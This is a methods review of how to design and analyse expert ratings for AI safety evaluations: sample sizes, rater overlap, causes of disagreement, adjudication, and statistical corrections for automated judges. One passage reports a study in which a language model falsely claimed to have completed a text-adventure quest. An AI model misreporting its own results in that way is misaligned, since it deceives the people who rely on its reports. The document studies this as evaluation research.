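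Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models that predict how offensive or toxic people find a text. One model matched the human ratings as well as possible, and the other was slightly worse. When the researchers measured how far each model's average prediction was from the average human rating, spending the budget on more ratings per item made it easier to tell the models apart. When they counted only which model came closer on each item, it was better to spend the budget on more items.

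In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) did the same for categories such as safe and unsafe. If a model only had to match the most common human answer, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five real datasets. If it had to match the whole spread of answers, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", the best designs used 40 to 240 ratings per item.

So the studies disagree mainly because they estimate different things. The translators' scores were needed only to produce an average for each system, and errors on single documents cancel in that average. The simulated models had to match what people as a group think of each item, which one rating can't measure. If every response in one pool divides experts equally, and in another pool all experts condemn half the responses and accept the rest, one rating per item would show 50% harm in both. Korn and Welty, who worked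 on both simulation studies, make a similar point in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), where they say that capturing the majority view takes more items and capturing the range of opinion takes more raters.

A team should be careful with the most extreme designs in these simulations. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, *Forest vs Tree* found that 500 ratings were enough to detect a difference in the spread of answers, at 80 ratings per conversation, which means only about six conversations were rated. Six can be enough in a simulation that makes the weaker model worse by the same proportion on every item. But in the invented pool, where fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, six random responses would usually include no harmful ones.

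Evidence from exams also favors using more items for an overall score. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human raters scoring two writing tasks per person gave a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for AI raters. Adding writing tasks, which correspond to prompts in a model evaluation, raised reliability for both human and AI raters.

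There is an exception that matters for safety studies. Random mistakes cancel in an average score, but they don't cancel in the rate of a rare event, because there are far more harmless items to misjudge than harmful ones. Suppose each expert misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| Severity level 0 in the invented pool | Estimated harm rate | Estimated harmful responses |
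|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0% | 88 |
| One rating per item | 2.9% | 253 |
| Majority of three ratings | 1.1% | 96 |

Rating more items with one expert each would only narrow the estimate around 2.9%. The majority vote works well here because the example assumes that experts make mistakes independently, which is too optimistic for responses that are hard to judge. Still, the example gives a good reason to collect several ratings per item wherever harm is rare and each sampled item represents many others.

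### When the same raters score many items

Both simulation studies treated the ratings of different items as if they came from unrelated people. In practice, the same few people score everything, so each rater's strictness and habits affect many ratings. Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this error. Its main dataset had 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The paper simulated repeat studies either by drawing one group of raters for all the conversations or by drawing new raters for each one. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 with the same raters throughout and 0.019 with new raters each time. The smaller value overstates the evidence, because no real study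 of this kind had new raters for every item.

Accounting for raters who score more than one item also increased the number of ratings needed. For a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the minimum total needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. For a measure based on the spread of answers, the best number of ratings per chatbot conversation rose from 40 to 100. One rating per item was still best for accuracy on the social media comments, so the result there supports collecting more ratings from more people, but not more ratings per item.

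The same problem occurs in the invented study. An analyst who averages the three experts' scores for each item and calculates a standard error from the spread of those averages gets 0.042. This standard error is correct for these three experts, but it is less than a third of the 0.136 that applies to experts in general.

To get the larger figure, the team has to record who gave each score. It can then fit a model with separate terms for items and raters, or resample both items and raters in a bootstrap. With three experts, either method gives only a rough answer. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, and the variance between three experts would be just as hard to estimate.

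### Three ways to assign items

In a *fully crossed* design, every expert scores every item. The standard agreement formulas apply, no expert can get an easier set of items, and the team can average three scores for each response. However, this design covers the fewest items.

With a *shared subset*, all the experts score some items in common and divide the rest, with one rating each. This takes fewer ratings than having every expert score every item. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written and human-written reviews of 82 research papers, and a second scientist repeated the work for 27 of the papers. This gave two judgments on each of 908 review comments, though the comments are clustered in only 27 papers.

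The shared items should be drawn at random from every stratum, and the experts should not know which items are shared. If they know, they may rate those items more carefully, and the agreement figure will then overstate agreement in the rest of the study. The team also has to average each shared item's scores before calculating a result for the pool, or an item with three ratings will count three times.

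In a *balanced incomplete* design, only some of the experts score each item, but every expert scores the same number of items and every pair of experts has the same number in common. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, used this design to study how well five models interpret what teachers say in interviews. Three of four trained raters scored each of 60 interpretations. Each of the four possible trios scored 15, so each rater scored 45 and any two raters had 30 in common.

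The reliability of a single rater was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion, and the average of three reached 0.74 to 0.78, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Han and colleagues used the consistency form of the ICC, which ignores differences in strictness. But in this design, an interpretation not scored by the strictest rater would get a higher average, so differences in strictness add error. The methods for incomplete designs that ten Hove and colleagues describe would suit this design better.

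The larger weakness is how the study paired models with interview excerpts. Each excerpt came with only one model's interpretation, so each model was scored on a different set of 12 excerpts, and a model that got clearer excerpts would look better. Using the same 12 excerpts for all five models would also have made 60 items and compared the models much more fairly, though on a narrower range of speech. Each trio could then have scored three interpretations from every model.

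Overlap between raters also lets a team estimate how strict each one is. In the English–German half of the study by Riley and colleagues, raters A, B and C scored the first batch of documents, B, C and D the second, and so on around a circle of seven raters. By comparing raters on the documents they share, the team can place all seven on one scale of strictness. The English–Chinese half used two separate groups of three, so a high average error score in one group could mean strict raters or poor translations, and the team can't tell which from the scores.

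*IdeaTaste* (2026) had a similar gap. It divided 192 research proposals and papers into six blocks of 32. Two of its 11 reviewers scored each block, so almost every reviewer scored only one. Each block covered all four research areas but only some of the models, so a strict pair of reviewers could lower the scores of the models in their block.

*Many-facet Rasch measurement* turns this kind of overlap into corrected scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied it to ratings of summaries on several criteria. In words, its equation is:

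log odds of the next score up = quality of the output − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

The model estimates all four parts together, so an output isn't penalized for having a strict rater. It assumes that each rater is equally strict with every output, so it can't correct for an expert who is strict only with one AI model's outputs.

For the invented study, the three plans and the option of single ratings compare like this at exactly 600 ratings:

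| Plan for three experts (invented data) | Items | Items that each pair shares | Standard error for these three experts | Standard error for experts in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 200 | 200 | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| Balanced incomplete, two experts per item | 300 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| 60 shared items, the rest scored once | 480 | 60 | 0.032 | 0.133 |
| Every item scored once | 600 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.132 |

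The last column barely changes because all four plans use the same three people. The last plan provides no way to measure agreement. With 60 shared items, the margin around a kappa of 0.77 would be about 0.16, compared with 0.09 in the crossed design.

A team that mainly wants to compare models should probably choose the shared subset. The invented study also has to check the judge and find rare harm among responses the judge rated safe. Both tasks need dependable scores for individual items, so three ratings per item are worth the smaller sample.

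If the team can recruit a fourth expert, it should copy the rotation that Han and colleagues used. Three of the four experts would score each of 200 items, which still takes 600 ratings but reduces each expert's share from 200 to 150. The standard error for experts in general would fall from 0.136 to 0.119, a bigger improvement than three experts could achieve by scoring any number of extra items.

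## Why do experts disagree, and what should be done about it?

In two 2026 studies, clinicians judged how safely chatbots had handled simulated mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed well in one study and poorly in the other.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They rated each of five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it noticed the risk, as best practice, suboptimal, potentially harmful or not relevant. They didn't know which chatbot they were reading.

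| VERA-MH comparison | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Judge (GPT-4o) with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| Judge and clinicians together, as four raters | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

The middle row makes the judge look better than it should, because the majority view of three clinicians contains fewer errors than one clinician's rating. Counting disagreements with individual clinicians is fairer. The judge and a clinician disagreed in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and two clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350, so the judge did about as well as another clinician would have. The clinicians all worked for the same company, which may have raised their agreement.

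Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found much less agreement. Their framework, SIM-VAIL, uses a language model to play users with problems such as depression or mania, and an automated judge to score the chatbots' replies. To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful), giving 488 ratings in total. The ICC between doctors was only 0.31.

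The 0.77 and the 0.31 aren't directly comparable because alpha and the ICC are different measures. The raters also worked under different conditions. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians were trained, saw the whole conversation and used a form with 30 specific items. The SIM-VAIL doctors were given an instruction sheet with examples, saw one exchange at a time and rated it on a single slider. None of them reported being a psychiatrist, although 17 of the 27 didn't state a specialty.

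### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

In SIM-VAIL, the judge's scores correlated 0.49 with a doctor's, while two doctors' scores correlated 0.41 with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. These correlations don't show that the judge is more accurate than a clinician.

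Random errors lower the correlation between two doctors more than the correlation between a doctor and a language model, because the model usually gives nearly the same score each time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, make this point about another study, in which a panel of models had an ICC of 0.47 and clinicians 0.43. They think the models' ICC was probably higher because they were more consistent, not because they judged better. A model can also match doctors closely because it shares their blind spots, and a correlation wouldn't reveal that it scored every reply too leniently.

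The choice of exchanges probably also made the judge look better. The researchers took similar numbers from each of the judge's ten score levels, which spreads out the judge's scores more than the doctors'. In a hypothetical example, any two raters, human or automated, correlate at 0.30 in the full pool. If the researchers pick items so that the variance of the judge's scores triples, the correlation between the judge and a doctor rises to 0.48, but the correlation between two doctors rises only to 0.41. The real effect may have been smaller, since it depends on how spread out the judge's scores were before selection.

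The 0.41 comes from just 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.56, which includes 0.49.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how selecting items that human raters disagree about can give an AI judge a false advantage. The study reanalyzed human ratings of three kinds of software text, including summaries of code. On the summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters at judging content, but a human put in the judge's place had the same apparent advantage. Choosing items because certain raters disagree lowers those raters' agreement, but it doesn't put a judge at the same disadvantage if that judge's scores weren't used to choose the items.

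Their fairer baseline scores each human against the median of the other humans, much as the judge is scored against the median of all the humans. By this measure, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than the humans overall.

### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | What the team will see |
|---|---|
| Slips | An expert gives the same item a different score on a second reading |
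| Unclear rubric | Disagreements cluster on one kind of item |
| Different harshness | One expert scores higher than another almost everywhere |
| Different professional standards | Each expert is consistent, but their reasons conflict |
| No single right answer | Experts who accept the same standard can defend different scores |

**Slips** are hard to measure because most studies show each item to an expert only once. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether chatbot answers met specific criteria in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how harshly physicians judged accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%.

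The other 81.8% includes real differences between the answers as well as disagreement. The published figures imply that about 60% of the total variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and that differences in harshness explain only about 4% of this disagreement. The rest comes from slips and differing views of particular cases. No physician graded a case twice, so the data can't separate the two. A team can measure slips by mixing 15 or 20 repeated items into each expert's list.

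**Unclear rubrics** can make experts who otherwise agree disagree sharply. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, but −0.34 on the five answers to the other question. The official grading rules didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

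Rubrics can also list several criteria without specifying which matters more when they conflict, a gap that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes. One rater may then prefer a response that is accurate but incomplete, while another prefers one that is complete but slightly wrong.

Raters differ in **harshness** most on borderline cases. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a language model play a text adventure and report whether it had completed its quest, and it sometimes falsely claimed success. Two people and three language-model runs then rated the same 28 cases, judging whether the model's closing speech had features such as treating the journey itself as the achievement. They said "yes" to between 15 and 26 of the cases, and all five agreed on only nine.

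Bronder and a professional game designer agreed on 14 of the 16 cases that an earlier model had flagged with confidence, but on only five of the 12 borderline ones. The designer said "yes" more often. The designer then judged the nine disputed cases again under plainer rules, taking 2.6 times as long over each, but changed only two of the seven "yes" verdicts among them. Bronder concludes that a rater's strictness comes from disposition and that clearer rules don't change it. That may be true, but seven verdicts from one person are weak evidence, compatible with a true rate of change anywhere from 4% to 71%.

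Changing the grading scale doesn't seem to help much either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales:

| Scale | ICC, average of 12 people | Implied ICC, one person | ICC between the human and model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
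| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement between people and models, but the task affected agreement far more. On that scale, the ICC was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences were and 0.517 for open-ended answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of numbers and not how many options raters had. A team with four well-described severity levels has little reason to switch to a 0–5 scale.

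*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor agreement between three psychiatrists mainly to **different professional standards**. After 90 minutes of joint training, the psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and was lowest for how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 out of 5 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

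Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve, but a rubric can resolve it for scoring purposes. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot is suboptimal if it doesn't disclose that it is an AI, so the clinicians using it didn't have to settle the question themselves. Their agreement shows that they could apply this rule, but they might not have chosen it.

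Some of the ICCs may also be low because the items barely differed in harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. If 5 was the best score, one psychiatrist's averages of more than 4.7 mean that almost nothing looked harmful to that rater.

**Some cases have no single right answer**, often because the experts don't know enough about the user. One of the psychiatrists said that the same response could suit one patient and harm another, and that two raters might imagine different patients. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, and in 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Adding the missing context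 is therefore worthwhile, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Fix the rubric, then train the experts

The first remedy is a pilot in which the experts independently score a batch of items from outside the final sample, then compare their reasons. When they disagree, the team works out whether someone misread the rubric or the rubric was unclear. If it was unclear, the team adds a rule and an example. In the invented study, the experts might disagree about a response that refuses a dangerous request but names a book containing the instructions.

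Written rules can help experts agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, one language model graded as critical 37 test cases that another had placed in a milder category. With a written severity rubric, two clinicians matched its reference grades on 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one level off, though one was still slightly lenient and the other slightly strict.

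More agreement doesn't always mean a better rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric that AI judges disagreed about most. This raised agreement between the judges (alpha) by 0.069 on a collection of summaries, but the judges' agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. The person responsible for the study should check that each new rule fits what the study is meant to measure.

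The second remedy is to train the experts with the revised rubric on fresh items that are also outside the sample. If they discussed items from the sample, they would later remember the agreed answers. The invented study's 192 items use 576 of its 600 ratings, which leaves enough for all three experts to score only eight practice items. Cutting the sample to 180 items would allow 20 practice items, for example ten for the pilot and ten for training, and would raise the standard error of the overall harm rate only from 1.33 to 1.37 points.

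Jafari and colleagues warn that after long training, experts' ratings can reflect conformity instead of independent judgment. A sensible limit is to train experts on what the rubric requires without pushing them toward one view on questions it leaves open.

### Calculate reliability before anyone discusses the scores

The experts then score the sample independently. In VERA-MH, the researchers calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Such feedback can catch a misunderstanding early, but later scores are then not completely independent. Alpha was 0.81 for the first batch and 0.77 for all three together. Each batch came from a different chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians had drifted or the later conversations were harder to rate. Mixing the chatbots within each batch would have avoided this problem.

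The team should calculate reliability as soon as the scores are locked. In the invented study, the three experts' independent scores had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. Suppose they then discuss the 32 items on which they split and reach agreement on 24:

| Invented data | Unanimous items | Split items | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 160 | 32 | 0.78 |
| After discussion | 184 | 8 | 0.94 |

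If the experts scored another 192 items, their reliability would probably be about 0.78 again. The 0.94 mainly measures how well they reach agreement when asked to. The discussion may well have improved the final labels, so the team can use those as its reference, but the reliability figure has to come from the first row.

Only then should the team adjudicate, using rules it wrote before scoring began. For the invented study, these could be:

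1. If the experts disagree about whether a response is harmful, or their grades differ by two or more levels, the item goes to an adjudicator. Otherwise the median grade stands.
2. The adjudicator is a fourth expert, blinded like the others, who also gets some unanimous items and isn't told which are which.
3. The adjudicator cites the part of the rubric that decides the case, or marks it as unresolved.
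4. The team keeps every original score.

Giving the adjudicator some unanimous items along with the disputed ones is useful because experts can agree on a wrong answer, and because an adjudicator who sees only disputed items may expect every one to be difficult. If one clause of the rubric keeps causing disputes, the team should fix it and have the experts rescore every item it affects, including those on which they agreed.

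VERA-MH used a simpler rule. It took the majority rating, or the psychologist's rating if all three clinicians differed, which happened in only one of the 450 sets of ratings.

### Average the scores or report the spread?

The case for a single score is strongest when experts disagree because of slips, since these largely cancel out. A single score also has practical value, because a company has to decide whether to release a model and a published harm rate needs one definition of harm.

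But an average can hide what the experts think. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 because it is safe and another gives it 2 because it never mentions being an AI, the average of 3.5 matches neither view. A majority vote discards the minority's view, even if the minority noticed a danger that the others missed. In VERA-MH, the clinicians split two to one on 113 of the 450 sets of ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

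Minority views can also disappear from automated scoring. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models score the bar exam answers. On the disputed answers, 22 models scored close to the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the stricter one. A team that picks the model judge that agrees best with the majority will tend to build this preference into all its later results.

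Reporting the spread of three experts' ratings gives little information about how opinion divides on a single item. If each expert independently makes a mistake on 10% of clear yes-or-no items, the three will split on 27% of them without any real difference of opinion. If the profession is evenly divided on an item, three experts will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. A split can therefore reflect either a difference of principle or noise.

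The choice can change the headline result, however. Suppose the invented study's 160 unanimous items are 70 harmful and 90 harmless, and the 32 splits are half two-to-one for harmful and half two-to-one for harmless:

| Experts needed to call a response harmful (invented data) | Harmful items in the sample | Estimated harm rate in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 70 | 2.9% |
| At least two | 86 | 5.75% |
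| At least one | 102 | 9.0% |

(The pool estimates assume that the three rules find 0, 1 and 2 harmful items at severity 0, 3, 5 and 10 at severity 1, 25, 34 and 43 at severity 2, and 42, 46 and 47 at severity 3.)

The 9.0% probably includes many false alarms, since a single mistaken vote can cause one. Still, readers should know that the estimate triples from the strictest rule to the loosest.

For an overall harm rate or a comparison of models, a majority vote or an average is usually the better headline, with results from the other rules reported beside it. To check a judge, the team should also report results separately for unanimous and split items, with a held-out human as the baseline. The spread of expert scores matters most when the scores will be used to train a safety classifier or choose which conversations a person reviews, because one expert's serious concern can be a good reason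 for caution. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to describe their professional approach before they start scoring, which would make it easier to tell afterward whether they disagreed because their standards differ or because someone made a mistake.

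## Can automated scores reduce the number of expert ratings?

An automated judge can reduce the number of expert ratings a study needs, but only if the final estimate still includes the experts' ratings. A reasonably good judge could perhaps reduce the number by a third to a half.

Many teams instead use a small expert sample to check how well the judge agrees with the experts. If the agreement looks high enough, they report the judge's scores alone. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim of Stanford University objects that this discards the expert ratings after the check. It also leaves the judge's errors in the results. If the invented team counts the judge's severity levels 2 and 3 as harmful, the judge's scores give a harm rate of 4%, but the true rate is 4.73%. Because the judge has scored the whole pool, its 4% has no sampling error, and a confidence interval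 would not show readers that it is wrong.

A certified judge can also produce a false finding. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) averaged the grades that six language models gave to 860 essays by US students learning English. On 30 random essays from each of four topics, the averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, which counts as "substantial" agreement. The models' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

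Higher agreement doesn't reliably prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with ordered grades, they were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks significant when the judge has little random error.

### Correcting the judge

The alternative is to use the expert ratings to measure the judge's average error, then remove it:

corrected estimate = judge's average over the pool + average of (expert score − judge score) over the sample

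Suppose the experts score 200 randomly drawn responses from the invented pool and find 12 harmful, or 6%. The judge flagged 10 of the same 200, or 5%, so the experts' rate is one percentage point higher. Adding that point to the 4% the judge flagged in the whole pool gives a corrected estimate of 5%. The experts' 6% was probably too high, because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged responses than the pool did.

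In a stratified sample, each difference counts as many times as its sampling weight. In the example used earlier, the experts found 1, 5, 34 and 46 harmful items among the 48 at each severity level. That is one more than the judge at level 0, five more at level 1, 14 fewer at level 2 and two fewer at level 3:

4% + (0.88 × 1/48 + 0.08 × 5/48 − 0.03 × 14/48 − 0.01 × 2/48) = 4% + 1.75% = 5.75%

The ordinary weighted mean was also 5.75%, because the judge gives every item in a stratum the same grade, so stratifying by its grades already uses all the information in them. The correction improves the estimate only if the team drew a simple random sample or the judge's scores vary within the strata.

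This method has several names, and machine-learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference*, a term from 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

Kim derives it using *doubly robust estimation*, which treats the ratings that experts did not give as missing data. A doubly robust estimate is valid if either the predictions of the missing ratings or the probabilities of observing a rating are correct. The team sets those probabilities when it draws the sample, so the estimate is valid even if the judge is poor.

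For example, a harmful response that the judge rated as severity 0 might have a 1 in 183 chance of being drawn for expert rating. It counts as about 183 harmful responses if it is drawn and 0 if it isn't, so on average it counts as 1, which is correct. A convenience sample has no sampling weights, so it can't correct for the judge's mistakes in this way.

### How a poor judge costs precision

A poor judge doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it can make it less precise than the experts' ratings alone. The loss or gain depends on the *squared correlation* between the judge's and the experts' scores, which is the share of the variance in the experts' scores that the judge's scores predict. For a simple random sample from the invented pool:

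| Judge's levels counted as harmful (invented data) | Squared correlation | Variance with the full correction | Variance with a tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.23 | 189% | 77% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.47 | 58% | 53% |

(Experts alone = 100%.)

Counting level 1 as harmful brings in 720 false alarms, and the full correction then nearly doubles the variance. The tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids this by reducing the judge's influence:

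tuned estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average over the pool − judge's average over the sample)

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best values here are 0.31 for the first row and 0.75 for the second. A team should normally use the tuned version and estimate λ from its own sample.

### How many ratings the correction saves

Kim's formula gives the number of expert ratings needed to match the precision of a larger study in which experts rate everything. Rearranged, it is:

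n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Here n is the number of expert ratings, N is the number of items the judge scores, n* is the number of ratings that experts alone would need, and ρ² is the squared correlation. In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7:

| Items the judge scores | Expert ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 61 |
| No limit | 60 |

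The number of expert ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60, because the judge can't predict the other 30% of the variance however many items it scores. Most of the reduction comes from the first few hundred automated scores.

These numbers are too optimistic when harm is rare. In the invented pool, the judge passes 168 harmful responses out of 10,000. A random sample of 65 would include none of them about a third of the time. The correction would then treat the judge as if it never missed harm, and the interval would be too narrow.

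Kim also considers judges that are better on some kinds of item than others. Suppose the judge scores 500 items in each of two strata, with a squared correlation of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 expert ratings then takes at least 94 ratings, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. By the same formula, sampling both strata at the same rate would take about 102, only eight more. Rating 150 items in the first stratum and 45 in the second would also reach the target, but it would use 195 ratings.

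In the cases Kim tested, unequal allocation saved at most 12.9%, when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1. When they were 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%. These figures assume that the experts' scores vary equally in both strata. In the invented pool, the scores vary much more at some severity levels than at others, and the ideal allocation needs about 28% fewer ratings than a proportional one.

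*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) gives the more general rule of collecting more expert ratings in strata where the judge's errors vary most. The size of the errors matters less. For example, if the judge is always exactly one grade too high in a stratum, a few ratings are enough to show it.

### When the judge is too weak

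Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a free Python package that applies the correction to means and common statistical tests. It comes with rules of thumb based on simulations:

| Squared correlation | Approximate kappa | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.4 | At least 0.6 | Worthwhile, with each expert rating worth about 1.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.43 to 0.6 | Small gains |
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.43 | Use the expert ratings alone |

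By this standard, the judge in *MHSafeEval*, with kappas of 0.33 and 0.39, would be too weak to help. Even a judge with a kappa of 0.4 helps only a little in a small study. With 30 expert ratings and 300 automated scores, it adds the equivalent of about 17 more expert ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert ratings for each model or condition being compared, and evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

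*The RAT* (2026) shows how little a weak judge contributes. It added 5,000 ratings from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human ratings in a test of a question-answering system, but the width of the interval fell only from 0.094 to 0.080 because the judge wrongly accepted too many failures. About 75 more human ratings would have narrowed the interval as much.

An automated judge can agree with experts on most responses without reducing the number of expert ratings needed. If 5% of responses are harmful and the judge flags a random 5%, it agrees with the experts on 90.5% of responses and gets the overall rate right. But its flags are uncorrelated with the experts' ratings, so the experts still need to rate just as many responses.

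Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a stricter limit for yes-or-no scores in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, and no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert ratings by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

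This limit is strict for safety studies, where success means a safe response. If a model responds safely 99% of the time, a judge must agree with the experts on more than 99% of the model's responses before it can save more than half of the expert ratings. Kim's example with a squared correlation of 0.7 requires that level of agreement.

The experts' own reliability also limits how closely automated scores can correlate with their ratings. In the earlier example, even a perfect automated judge would have a squared correlation of only 0.46 with one expert's scores, or 0.72 with the average of three, which requires three ratings per item.

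A team with a weak judge can try to improve the judge's instructions, but only using items outside the expert sample. If the team rewrites the instructions after looking at disagreements in the sample, the judge will fit those items better than the rest of the pool, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking. The invented team could revise the instructions using its practice items, which are already outside the sample.

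(evalstats doesn't yet handle stratified designs. The R package stratsampling, by Mozer and colleagues, does.)

### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A judge can give more information if it reports the probability of each grade as well as its final choice. For example, it may grade two responses as severity 0 but give one a 1% chance of being harmful and the other a 30% chance. Because these probabilities vary within a severity level, the correction could help even in the invented study.

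*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this on news sentences, hate-speech comments and reports of protests. Three models gave a probability for each category, and Wang and Li used the most likely category as the single label. They then used human labels to correct estimates of how the categories differed between groups, such as left-leaning and centrist news outlets.

With the full correction, using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the typical error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8%. Without any human correction, probabilities did better in only five of the nine, so they are not a substitute for human labels.

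Wang and Li also tested a version that first learns from the human labels how to use the models' output. At the small budgets they highlighted, using probabilities in this version reduced the number of human labels needed by 5.7% to 11.9% for the news sentences and 6.8% to 11.1% for the protest reports. For hate speech, the reduction ranged from about zero to 5.7%.

Their results also show why tuning matters. On the hate-speech comments, the full correction with single labels gave larger errors than human labels alone for all three models. The version tuned on the human labels and given probabilities gave smaller errors than human labels alone in all nine combinations.

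### What the savings depend on

All these methods treat the experts' scores as correct, so any harm that the experts overlook will be missing from the corrected estimate too.

Planning the sample also requires a guess at the squared correlation, usually from a pilot. If a pilot of 30 items gives 0.7, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.85. If the true value is 0.47, a study with 2,000 automated scores needs 111 expert ratings, not 65. With only 65, the corrected estimate would still be unbiased, but it would be as precise as one from about 119 expert ratings alone, instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

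Reusing a correction on a new model is riskier because it can bias the result. In the invented pool, the experts' harm rate is 0.73 points above the judge's. Suppose a new model gives harmful responses 20% of the time, and the judge misses the same share of harmful responses and flags the same share of harmless ones as before. The judge will then flag 13.7% of the new responses. Adding the old 0.73 points gives 14.4%, far below the true 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns of this kind of failure when the items used for the correction differ from those in the test.

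The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from disease screening, handles this case. It uses the judge's error rates instead of the average difference:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false alarm rate)

For the new model, this gives (0.137 − 0.010) / (0.645 − 0.010), or 20%. But it works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

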